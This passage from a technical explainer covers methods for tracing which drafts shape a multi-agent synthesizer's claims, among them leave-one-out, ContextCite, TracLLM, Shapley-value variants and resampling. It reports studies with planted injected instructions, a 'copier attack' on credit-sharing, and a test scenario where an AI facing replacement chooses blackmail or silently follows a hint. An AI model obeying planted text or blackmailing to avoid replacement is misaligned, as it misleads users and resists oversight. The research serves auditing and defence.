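A larger drop means the method found more important sources. In the clinic example, removing draft A gives a top-1 drop of log 0.80 − log 0.60 = 0.29. The top-2 drop, from removing A and B, depends on the unrounded value of the 0.00 for draft C. If that value is 0.001, the drop is 6.7.

The *linear datamodeling score* measures how well a method's source scores predict the effects of random removals. For each removal, the tester adds up the scores of the remaining sources to predict the effect, then measures the actual probability of the statement. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements. It is 1 if the method ranks all the removals correctly and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance.

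The linear datamodeling score ignores the size of the effects, so a high score is good evidence about which drafts mattered more but poor evidence about how much they mattered. Over all eight rows of the clinic table, the leave-one-out scores of 0.20, 0.20 and −0.10 get a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, which is almost perfect. But the leave-one-out scores for A and B add up to a predicted drop in probability of 0.40 when both are removed, while the real drop is 0.80.

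Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied both measures to questions about Wikipedia articles (TyDi QA), questions that require several documents (HotpotQA) and summaries of news stories (CNN DailyMail), with up to 1,000 examples from each. Two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the responses. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. It also came out ahead in a further test with the larger Llama-3-70B. Analysing a response with 32 removals takes about 32 times as much compute as writing it, but the same passes can be reused to analyse every sentence in the response.

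In another ContextCite experiment, Llama-3-8B judged whether its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets were correct. It was given either the whole text or only the sources with the highest ContextCite scores, and its judgments were considerably more accurate with the selected sources. A reviewer could use a trace in the same way, by finding the passages that influenced a claim and then checking whether they support it.

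### Results since 2024

Later tests have been less favourable, especially where a model could have known the answer without its sources. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal methods could distinguish between claims a model took from its input and claims it made from memory. On AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 on six models. ContextCite, with 64 removals per claim on the model Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.507. The paper's explanation is that after one passage is removed, the model can often produce the same value from another passage or from memory, so the value's probability hardly changes.

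The clinic's patient numbers are an easy case because no model could have learned them in training. A draft that gives the capital of France is a much harder case. The synthesizer would write "Paris" with or without the draft, so a score near zero would be correct, because the draft supports the claim but did not influence it.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to label each source as either used or covered by the model's own knowledge. It sets negative scores to zero, divides each score by the total, and labels a source as used if its share is at least 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of sources. Drafts A and B would each have a share of one half, above the threshold of one third, so the rule would label both as used. It would wrongly label draft C, which lowered the probability of the claim, as covered by the model's own knowledge.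 At least one source will reach the threshold whenever any score is even slightly above zero, so a tracer should also check the original scores.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are enough to guarantee a good approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, assuming the model's behaviour is stable in a certain sense.

### Searching long inputs with TracLLM

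When the drafts are long, most of their text has nothing to do with a given claim, and a tracer can save work by discarding large parts of it early. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, do this with a repeated halving search. The user chooses how many texts to look for, five by default. Suppose that the input consists of 112 passages:

1. TracLLM divides them into eight groups of 14 and scores each group for its contribution to the answer.
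2. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
3. It splits each of the five into two groups of seven, scores all ten, and again keeps the best five.
4. It continues until the five remaining groups contain one passage each.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages. Wang and colleagues ran the search separately with three ways of scoring a group: how likely the answer is with only that group in the input, how much the probability drops without the group, and how much the group adds on average when combined with various sets of the others (an estimate of its Shapley value). Each search returns its top passages with their scores. TracLLM then gives each passage its highest score from the three searches and returns the highest-ranked passages.

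Wang and colleagues planted text in the input so that they would know the correct result. In one test, they divided documents of about 11,000 words into 100-word passages and inserted, at five random places, an instruction telling the model to give a particular wrong answer. When Llama-3.1-8B gave that answer, they checked whether each method could find the passages containing the instruction. *Precision* is the share of the returned passages that contained the instruction, and *recall* is the share of the passages containing it that the method returned.

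| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 |
| Each passage scored alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Leave-one-out did badly because the instruction appeared five times, so removing one copy changed little. A thorough Shapley calculation was about as accurate as TracLLM but took 1,876 seconds.

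The method in the third row gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the wrong answer is with that passage alone. Surprisingly, it worked as well as TracLLM with a hundredth of the computation. For the clinic, its scores would come from three rows of the table: 0.80 for draft A, 0.80 for B and 0.00 for C. It is a sensible first step when there is little time for tracing.

Scoring each text alone fails when texts have an effect only in combination. In another test, one planted text contained the statement that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and a second contained an instruction to answer the question with Bob's favourite phrase. Neither produces the wrong answer without the other. Scoring texts alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. The same could happen with drafts. If one gave last year's number of patients and another gave this year's,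 the synthesizer would need both to calculate the percentage change.

That test used GPT-4o-mini, which was available only as a service. TracLLM therefore had the model write new answers from parts of the input and used BLEU to measure how many words they shared with the original answer. This worked well for the short answers in these tests, but the wording of a synthesized report of several pages would vary from run to run for reasons unrelated to the missing text.

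Planted instructions are also easier to find than the influence of an ordinary draft. They are meant to control the whole answer, and removing the five passages that TracLLM identified usually stopped them from working. In a test closer to normal use, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the 303 comments from an online discussion about cheese sliding off pizza. One comment was a joke recommending glue in the sauce, which Google's AI search had once repeated as advice. TracLLM ranked the joke as most responsible for the model's bad answer. For ordinary questions with 50 retrieved texts, the text that TracLLM ranked highest supported the model's answer 77% of the time, according to GPT-4o-mini. In the other cases, TracLLM may have picked the wrong text, or the model may have relied on a text that did not support its answer.

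### Whole drafts or sentences

Removing a whole draft shows whether it mattered, but not which part of it did. Removing single sentences is more precise, but it can change what the remaining text means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. Drafts have the same problem with phrases such as "this figure" or "the increase described above".

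A practical compromise is to remove whole drafts first, then test parts of the drafts that affect the answer. Liu and colleagues found good support for this on HotpotQA, where the effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. The correlation would probably be weaker for a draft that states its main figure in the introduction, a table and the conclusion, because removing any one of these leaves the figure in the other two.

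The size of the pieces also affects how well a method appears to work. In one comparison, TracLLM had a precision of 0.57 and a recall of 0.99 with paragraphs, and a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.54 with sentences. It returned five pieces each time, and the averages imply that the planted text was spread over about three paragraphs or between six and seven sentences. About two of the five paragraphs it returned therefore had to be wrong, and five sentences were too few to include all the planted text. Scores from studies that divided the text differently may not be comparable.

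### Deleting or replacing

Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove text by deleting it. They call this a design choice and mention inserting a placeholder as an alternative, but do not compare the two. The choice could matter a good deal for drafts because deleting one, besides removing information, shortens the prompt and makes an instruction such as "merge these three drafts" incorrect. In the clinic example, deleting draft A also turns a two-to-one majority for the figure 480 into a tie, and the synthesizer may respond to the tie as much as to the loss of A's text.

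A placeholder such as "Draft A is unavailable" keeps the labels and the number of drafts, but it may lead the model to comment on the missing draft. Substituting a text on a different subject can keep the length about the same, but Farmanfarmaian's experiment with unrelated solutions showed that such a text can itself do harm.

The narrowest change is to edit only one fact in a draft. A tracer could change 480 to 440 in drafts A and B, and adjust any sentence that depends on it. If the new answers say that patient numbers rose by a tenth, the phrase "a fifth" must have depended on that figure. This is stronger evidence than a deletion provides, because the tracer can predict what the new answer will say, not just that the old one will become rarer. The tracer must already have a fact to test, so this method works best after leave-one-out or a comparison of the texts has suggested one.

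### The order of the drafts

Deleting draft A also moves draft B from second place to first. If the synthesizer gives more weight to whichever draft comes first, part of the measured effect is due to the new order.

How much a document's position matters depends on the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. On the 500 English questions, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Earlier work had found a drop of more than 20 points for GPT-3.5, so newer models are much less sensitive to position. Most of them still did best when the document with the answer was near the beginning or the end. The accuracy of DeepSeek's models varied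 less with position when they reasoned before answering.

Finding one relevant document differs from merging drafts that are all relevant. Choosing between competing drafts is more like answering a multiple-choice question, which Li and colleagues also tested, always putting the correct option in the same position. In English, with an instruction to think step by step, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points, so a model that is steady in one setting can be sensitive to order in another.

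*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found no such pattern in summaries. It had GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarise 500 or 1,000 public comments at a time, and scored how well each summary represented each comment. The average score did not rise or fall consistently with a comment's position in the list. This task is closer to merging drafts, but the evidence is limited. The scores came from a trained model whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's, which makes small effects hard to see. The study also didn't reorder the same comments, so it can't show whether a particular comment would have scored better in another position.

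A tracer can measure the effect of order by shuffling the drafts without removing any. Three drafts have six possible orders. If the probability of "rose by a fifth" ranges from 0.70 to 0.90 across them, a drop of 0.20 after a deletion is not good evidence of influence. Averaging over orders in every condition is better still. For leave-one-out with three drafts, that means scoring six orders of the full set and two orders of each pair, which takes 12 rescoring passes instead of four. If the tracer uses reruns instead, shuffling the drafts before each one requires no additional runs.

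## Handling drafts that repeat or build on one another

Leave-one-out underestimates a draft's influence when another draft contains the same information. In the clinic example, removing draft A or draft B alone lowers the probability of "rose by a fifth" by 0.20, but removing both lowers it by 0.80, because the synthesizer can get the figure 480 from either draft.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) describes an extreme case in which documents A and B have the same good content and C has nothing useful. Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of almost zero, because when either is removed, its content is still available in the other. Discarding both because of their low scores would remove all the useful content.

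The remedy that takes the least computation is to remove matching drafts together. If comparing the texts shows that A and B both support a claim, the tracer can remove both and measure again. This shows whether the claim depended on the pair, but not how much each draft contributed. With more drafts, there may be no obvious groups to remove, because the drafts may overlap in different places.

### Shapley values

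In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. Applied to drafts, the rule treats them as joining the synthesizer's input one at a time. A draft's credit, called its *Shapley value*, is the change in the claim's probability when that draft joins, averaged over all possible orders of joining. These orders are hypothetical and unrelated to where the drafts appear in the prompt.

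Three drafts have six orders. The changes below all come from the clinic table.

| Order of arrival | Change when A joins | Change when B joins | Change when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 |

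The usual formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For a draft *i* among *n* drafts,

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ P(claim | S and *i*) − P(claim | S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other drafts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of drafts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the drafts in S arrive before *i*. For draft A, the four possible sets are the empty set, B alone, C alone, and B with C:

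φ(A) = ⅓ (0.80 − 0.00) + ⅙ (0.90 − 0.80) + ⅙ (0.60 − 0.00) + ⅓ (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.45

The three Shapley values add up to 0.80, the difference between the claim's probability with all the drafts and with none. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.30. Shapley values also give equal credit to drafts that make the same difference in every combination, and zero to a draft that never makes a difference. Adding a draft's values for two claims gives its value for both. Shapley's is the only rule with all four properties.

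A Shapley value shares credit among drafts but doesn't predict the effect of removing one. Draft A's value is 0.45, but removing A lowers the probability by 0.20 if B is still present and by 0.60 if B has already been removed.

The main drawback is that the number of combinations doubles with every draft. Three drafts have 8 combinations, eight have 256 and sixteen have 65,536. For three drafts, the calculation is practical even for a tracer who can only count reruns. With 20 reruns for each of the eight combinations, the standard error of A's value would be about 0.06, much lower than the 0.14 for A's leave-one-out score with 20 reruns per condition. However, it takes 160 reruns instead of 40.

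With more drafts, a tracer can average over a random sample of orders or use KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear formula to a sample of combinations. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, adapted KernelSHAP to AI search. They rescored the original answer with different sets of documents, using at most ten sets per document. They also skipped a standard step that assumes the inputs are independent, because retrieved documents often overlap. Drafts that answer the same question overlap even more.

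### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

Ye and Yoganarasimhan did the full calculation for AI summaries of Amazon reviews, so the errors of cheaper rules can be measured against it. They wrote 48 questions about 24 products and retrieved the eight most relevant reviews for each question. GPT-4o then wrote a summary from each of the 255 non-empty combinations of reviews and scored each summary four times, from 0 to 10, for how much relevant information it covered. This cost about $1.30 per question. For a question about the quality of a game controller, the most valuable review, with a value of 1.83, said that this product worked, unlike others. The least valuable, with a value of 0.17, was mostly about quick shipping and a grandson's Christmas present.

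The shortcut Cluster Shapley turns each review into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups reviews whose embeddings are close, calculates Shapley values for the groups, and splits each group's value equally among its members. Two reviews that praised the controller's price without details had exact Shapley values of 0.59 and 0.53, and Cluster Shapley gave both 0.58.

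| Method | Average percentage error | Average absolute error | Share of the full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit for every review | 157.86% | 0.33 | 0 |
| Credit in proportion to relevance | 31.93% | 0.34 | 0 |
| Cluster Shapley, large groups | 26.49% | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Cluster Shapley, small groups | 11.85% | 0.09 | 0.60 |

Ye and Yoganarasimhan emphasise the percentage errors, which make equal credit look far worse than credit by relevance, but the absolute errors of the two rules are almost the same. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is close to zero, so equal credit probably does badly mainly on reviews that contributed almost nothing. It doesn't misjudge the important reviews five times as badly as credit by relevance does. The errors on minor reviews are still a real fault for tracing, since they would lead a reviewer to check drafts that hardly mattered.

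Grouping drafts by overall similarity is risky. The three clinic drafts might differ in only one number, so an embedding model would probably place them close together. Cluster Shapley would then give each draft a third of the 0.80, and the only draft with the correct figure would get as much blame as the other two. Grouping drafts by whether they support the particular claim is safer because it separates C from A and B.

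### MaxShapley

Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, avoid testing combinations altogether. Their method uses the question, the sources and the finished answer:

1. A language model splits the answer into key points.
2. The model scores how well each source supports each key point.
3. For any set of sources, the value of a key point is the highest support score in the set. The total value is the weighted sum over key points.
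4. The program calculates exact Shapley values for this total, which needs only sorting and arithmetic.

The calculation in step 4 is simple because only the best source counts. Suppose three sources support a key point with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. All three scores reach 0.3, so the sources split the first 0.3 equally and get 0.1 each. The two strongest split the next 0.3 and get 0.15 each. The strongest alone gets the last 0.3. The values are 0.55, 0.25 and 0.10, which add up to 0.9.

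Patel and colleagues tested MaxShapley on 295 questions from three datasets, with six candidate sources per question. Two people had marked the relevant sources. The test compared these with the same number of top-scoring sources using the Jaccard index, which is the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. On MuSiQUE, whose questions require combining two facts, MaxShapley reached 0.88 with 5.4% of the tokens used by the full Shapley calculation. KernelSHAP needed 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

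These are good results for finding relevant sources, but they don't show which sources the model used. MaxShapley never reruns or rescores the synthesizer with a source missing, so it would give the same scores if the synthesizer had ignored every draft and written the same answer from memory. In the clinic example, suppose the key points are that patient numbers rose and that they rose by a fifth. All three drafts support the first point, and A and B support the second. With equal weights and support scores of 0 or 1, A and B get about 0.42 each and C gets 0.17. Draft C made the phrase less likely, but MaxShapley can't give it a negative score because adding a source never lowers the highest support score.

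It also doesn't account for corroboration. If A fully supports a claim, B can't raise the highest score. In the clinic table, by contrast, a second draft with 480 raised the probability from 0.80 to 0.90. Patel and colleagues suggest future work on a version that gives higher scores when sources agree.

On two of the three datasets, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the full Shapley calculation did. Patel and colleagues attribute this to unstable grading. The full calculation has a model grade a new answer for every combination, and two answers that mean the same to a human reader received average grades of 0.3 and 1.0. This is a good reason to test whether a specific claim appears instead of grading whole answers. But the comparison favours MaxShapley because the labels mark relevance, which MaxShapley also measures.

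A document's relevance can differ greatly from how much the model uses it. Randl and colleagues compared a search component's ranking of documents with each document's Shapley-style influence on the answer. The answering models often didn't use the top-ranked document or relied mainly on one ranked lower. In some setups these mismatches affected over 70% of questions, even when the comparison covered only the top three documents. A support score from a language model is a more careful judgment than a search ranking, but it also doesn't show whether the answering model used the text.

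### When one draft copies another

Shapley values treat identical drafts identically, even if one agent wrote the text and another copied it. If a draft by itself raises a claim's probability from 0 to 0.80 and an exact copy has no further effect, the original and the copy each get 0.40. With four copies, the original and each copy get 0.16. An agent that submitted the same text four times would collect four shares. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, call this a copier attack, although agents that share notes can produce it unintentionally.

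The equal split fairly describes what influenced the synthesizer, which received two texts with the same content and had no reason to weight the earlier one more heavily. But it is misleading for a reviewer who wants to find where an error began. Correcting the copy would leave the original in place, and whatever caused the mistake could cause it again.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, correct the split by restricting the order of arrival. If B copied from A, only orders in which A arrives before B count. Suppose that this is how draft B got the figure 480. The clinic table then leaves three orders: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Averaging over them gives

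draft A: (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.73

draft B: (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.17

draft C: (−0.10 − 0.20 + 0.00) / 3 = −0.10

The total is still 0.80, but most of B's credit has moved to A. B keeps 0.17 because repeating the figure made the synthesizer more likely to use it. An exact copy with no such effect would get zero credit.

The method can also give drafts individual weights, for example because the tracer trusts some less. A program builds each order from the last place to the first. At each step, a draft is eligible if every draft that must come after it already has a place. The probability of a permitted order is proportional to the product, over all places, of

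(weight of the chosen draft × number of eligible drafts) / (sum of the eligible drafts' weights).

A heavier draft tends to arrive later, when other drafts may already have supplied its content. If all weights are equal, every permitted order is equally likely.

Suppose the tracer doesn't know whether B copied A but doubts B's independence, and so gives B a weight of 3 and A and C weights of 1. The values become 0.585 for A, 0.305 for B and −0.090 for C. Since the data can't show whether 3 is the right weight, Lee and colleagues recommend varying it, which they call priority sweeping. As B's weight goes from almost zero to very large, B goes from always arriving first to always arriving last, and its value falls from 0.80, which it achieves alone, to 0.20, its leave-one-out score. This range shows a reviewer that any single value for B depends mostly on an assumption about B.

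The tests in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* used training images and census data, so the case for using the method to trace drafts still rests on argument. The method also requires knowing which drafts copied from which. Two drafts with the same wrong figure may share a source, or two runs of the same model may have made the same mistake independently. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) makes the related point that dividing credit along a pipeline, where some data derive from other data, requires stating what the units are, which predecessors each one can have, and how much each combination is worth.

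### A test with 20 models

The generalised method of Lee, Tang and colleagues penalises unwanted orders instead of forbidding them. With equal individual weights, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(−β*V*), where *V* is the total strength of the priorities that the order violates and β sets how much violations matter. Because violations are allowed, the method can handle circular priorities. For example, people can prefer model X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which no order can fully satisfy.

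They applied it to a system similar to those where draft tracing is useful. Twenty models had each answered the 80 two-turn prompts of MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B merged the answers from a given set of models into one, then graded the result from 1 to 10 in a separate call. The set's value was its average grade. Two kinds of priority could affect the order in which models arrived: human preferences between pairs of models, taken from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and an individual weight that made open-source models arrive earlier.

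| Priorities | Highest-valued model | GPT-4's value and rank |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Shapley values) | GPT-4 | 1.26, first |
| Human preferences, at full strength | GPT-4 | 6.85, first |
| Both priorities, at full strength | Guanaco-33B, 3.98 | 1.05, fourth |

All three rows use the same answers and grades. GPT-4's value rises to 6.85 because human preferences place it early in almost every order, and its answers alone earn a high grade that later models can hardly improve. Favouring open-source models moves GPT-4 towards the end of the order. Even a mild preference for open-source models, without the human comparisons, put Guanaco-33B ahead of GPT-4. Lee and colleagues conclude that priority-aware valuation is "not a one-button operation", and that evaluators should report how the values change with the priorities.

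The models are old, but that hardly matters for this conclusion. A bigger limitation for tracing is that the experiment doesn't test whether order can identify the source of copied content, because the models answered separately and the priorities reflected an evaluator's preferences. A log showing that B's author read A leaves much less choice about which should come first. The number of model calls is another obstacle. Each new set of models required 320, and a naive calculation for all 19 combinations of priorities tried would have needed on the order of 100 million.

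### Drafts written from earlier drafts

If B's author read A, deleting A from the synthesizer's input doesn't remove what B took from it, and no rule for sharing credit can solve this problem. The *direct effect* of A is the change in the claim's probability when we delete A from the synthesizer's input and leave every other draft unchanged. The *total effect* also includes A's influence through later drafts.

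Suppose that draft B in the clinic example is a revision of A and always keeps A's figure of 480. Deleting A from the final input lowers the probability of "rose by a fifth" from 0.80 to 0.60, so the direct effect of A is 0.20. Suppose also that B's author, working without A, would write the correct 420 half the time and 480 the other half. The probability is 0.60 when B is wrong and C is correct, and is assumed to be zero when both are correct. The average is 0.30, so the total effect of A is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

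When each draft revises the previous one and the synthesizer receives only the last version, the first draft has no direct effect on the answer. It may still be the source of every figure in the answer.

Measuring the total effect requires rerunning everything after A:

1. Keep the instructions and all the texts that the system wrote before A.
2. Leave A out, or have its author write a replacement.
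3. Rerun every call that had read A, then every call that had read the output of those calls, and so on to the final answer.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the claim appears.
5. Do the same number of runs with the original A in place, again rerunning everything after it.

Step 5 matters because later drafts vary by chance even when A stays the same. Comparing the new runs with only the original answer would mix this variation with A's effect.

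The compute needed depends on how the drafts connect. In recursive self-aggregation with 16 drafts and random groups of four, one original draft goes into four of the next 16 texts on average. If it goes into exactly four, about 12 of the 16 texts in the following round will have at least one of those four as input. After that, almost every text needs rerunning, so each repetition takes nearly as much compute as the original run. This might be reasonable for one important claim in a report, but hardly for every sentence.

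### Resampling what comes after

The closest research on total effects concerns the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 such texts by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect solution for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The texts averaged 144 sentences. To measure the importance of a sentence, they did the following:

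1. Cut the text just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place and everything after it.
2. Let the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
3. Discard continuations from step 1 in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the final answers from the two sets, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

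Step 3 avoids a mistake that is also easy to make with drafts. If the replacement contains the same idea, an unchanged answer doesn't show that the idea was unimportant.

They also measured the effect of one sentence on a particular later one. The importance of sentence S for a later sentence F is

P(F appears | S is kept) − P(F appears | a sentence with a different meaning replaces S).

F counts as appearing in the continuation if some sentence there is close enough to F in meaning. In the adaptation to drafts, S is a draft and F is a claim in the final answer. A negative result would mean the draft made the claim less likely.

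When Bogdan and colleagues stopped a model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer, calculations changed the answer most. When the model could continue reasoning, sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more, because a plan often determined which calculations followed. A similar pattern is likely in a chain of drafts. A wrong figure may be attributed to the draft where it first appears, even though the method that produced it came from an earlier draft.

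Bogdan and colleagues note that resampling measures the total effect. To estimate direct effects, they blocked the model's attention to a sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 texts, but the average correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences less than five apart, which leave less room for indirect effects.

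### Removed content that comes back

A model can write a removed idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how often this happens. They remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the continuation for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they cut the text at that point and resample. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of times its content reappears before it stops coming back or the program reaches a limit.

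Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant is about to be replaced and finds emails that it could use for blackmail. Sentences about the assistant's own survival were the easiest to remove, typically disappearing after one to four rounds of removal, while plans were harder to remove. When the researchers compared the original outcomes only with runs in which the removed content never came back, plans had a marked effect on whether the model chose blackmail and survival statements had almost none. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had shown roughly equal importance for every kind of sentence, partly because removed content could return unnoticed.

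For drafts, the two comparisons measure different effects. In the clinic example, B's author repeats the error half the time without A, so A's total effect is 0.50. If the tracer keeps only the runs in which 480 never reappears in B, the probability of the phrase falls to zero and the effect is 0.80. A reviewer deciding whether to rerun one agent needs the 0.50, which is the effect of draft A. The 0.80 is the effect of the figure 480, whichever draft supplied it, so it shows whether the phrase depended on that figure.

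Deleting draft A could fail to remove its influence if a revision based on it remains, even if the revision never mentions A and repeats none of its sentences. Another experiment by Macar and colleagues found a similar effect. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and selected 40 cases in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first part of its reasoning into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, and no single sentence accounted for it.

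Their results also give a reason to have A's original author write the replacement when draft A is removed. Sentences written by hand or taken from another model's reasoning changed a model's decisions much less than alternatives resampled from the model itself at the same point. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of the handwritten insertions and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

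Both papers studied steps in one model's reasoning, where each sentence can draw on everything before it. Separate drafts come from separate calls, possibly to different models, and an agent may see only a summary of another's work. A removed idea might return less often across drafts, because fewer later drafts were written with access to what prompted it. But copies of the same model tend to repeat one another's mistakes, as Farmanfarmaian found by comparing wrong answers. These experiments don't establish how resilient a draft's content is, but the procedure for measuring resilience can be applied to drafts with little change.

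### Asking agents to disregard a colleague

*Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of removing an agent without rerunning the whole debate. In the paper's debates, each agent answers a question, reads the other agents' answers and revises its own twice. A majority vote decides the team's answer. The method, IntrospecLOO, adds one more round in which the remaining agents must rethink the question while "disregarding the response from" a named agent. By the paper's count, the tokens needed to repeat the debate without one agent grow with the number of rounds and the square of the number of agents, while those needed for the extra round grow only with the number of agents.

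The table gives the team's accuracy, in percent, on school mathematics problems (GSM) and general-knowledge questions (MMLU). The strong agents ran on GPT-3.5 and the weak ones on Baichuan2-7B. Each test removes or disregards one strong agent.

| Task and team | Full debate | Debate rerun without the agent | Agent disregarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM, one strong and three weak | 56.8 | 32.0 | 46.8 |
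| GSM, two strong and two weak | 79.7 | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| MMLU, two strong and two weak | 59.0 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| GSM, two strong and one weak | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |

The two methods give close results in the second and third rows, as Cui and colleagues say they generally do, but they differ in the first and last. In the first row, where the team had a single strong agent, removing that agent lowered the others' accuracy by 24.8 points, while asking them to disregard it lowered their accuracy by only 10. By the time of the request, the weak agents had already revised their answers twice with the strong agent's solution in view, and they could still see their own improved answers. In the last row, removal made almost no difference, while the request raised accuracy by 5 points.

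Both models are several generations old, and current ones follow instructions much better. But even an agent that perfectly ignores a colleague's text still has its own revised answer and those of the others, which may all contain what the colleague contributed. The same problem arises when a tracer asks a synthesizer to merge the drafts "without using draft A" and draft B is a revision of A. The request takes one call and may help decide which drafts are worth testing, but a small change in the answer is poor evidence that the draft had little influence.

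## Using attention weights to estimate influence

Ablation takes extra passes through the model for every answer a tracer checks. Using attention weights takes much less computation, because the synthesizer already computes them as it writes. If its attention heads gave most of their weight to draft A as it wrote "rose by a fifth", that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the phrase came from A.

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, don't give access to the weights, so the tracer often has to recompute them. Buchmann and Gurevych note in *Citation Failure* (2025) that this usually takes one more pass over the finished text, while ContextCite needs 32 or more.

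### Adding up the weights

For one head, the calculation adds up the weights that the head gave to all the tokens of a draft while the model was writing one token of the sentence. It then averages these totals over the tokens of the sentence:

attention(draft) = (1/*n*) Σ Σ weight(*i*, *j*),

where *j* runs over the *n* tokens of the sentence and *i* over the tokens of the draft. The simplest attribution score averages the result over all heads.

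This score favours long drafts. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives a 1,000-token draft five times as much as a 200-token draft, whatever they contain. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found early-layer heads in small reasoning models that spread their weight almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, so the longest part of the text got the largest total. Dividing by draft length creates the opposite problem, because one decisive figure in a long draft then counts for little. Models also put a good deal of weight on a few tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first one, which are called attention sinks.

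Averaging over heads can also hide the useful ones. Zhang and colleagues traced an algebra mistake by a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The correct answer was 6*r*² − 4*r* − 24, but the model lost the −24 because it wrote in its reasoning that "C is 0", where C was the constant term. Attention averaged over all heads went mostly to nearby words. One head in a middle layer gave an earlier remark, "But 0r^3 is just 0, so we can ignore that," about five times the weight that the average gave it. The remark was correct, but it was about the *r*³ term, which the model had apparently confused with the constant term. This is a single case, and someone has to know which head to examine.

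### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words influence a model's output. They used recurrent networks, an older design, with a single attention layer. On film reviews, the rank correlation between each word's attention weight and the effect of leaving that word out was only about 0.3. They also looked for different weights that would give the same output. The network classified one review as negative with most of its attention on "waste", and the output was almost the same when the attention was on "was" instead.

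Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second test. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each review and left the rest of the network unchanged, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Finding another possible explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong. On some tasks, attention was hardly needed. A network sorting business news from world news scored 0.960 with equal weights on all words and 0.964 with learned weights.

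Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first test convincing, and that test matters most for tracing because a tracer measures influence by leaving a text out. Current models have many attention heads, so researchers can also ask which heads predict the effect of an ablation.

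### AT2

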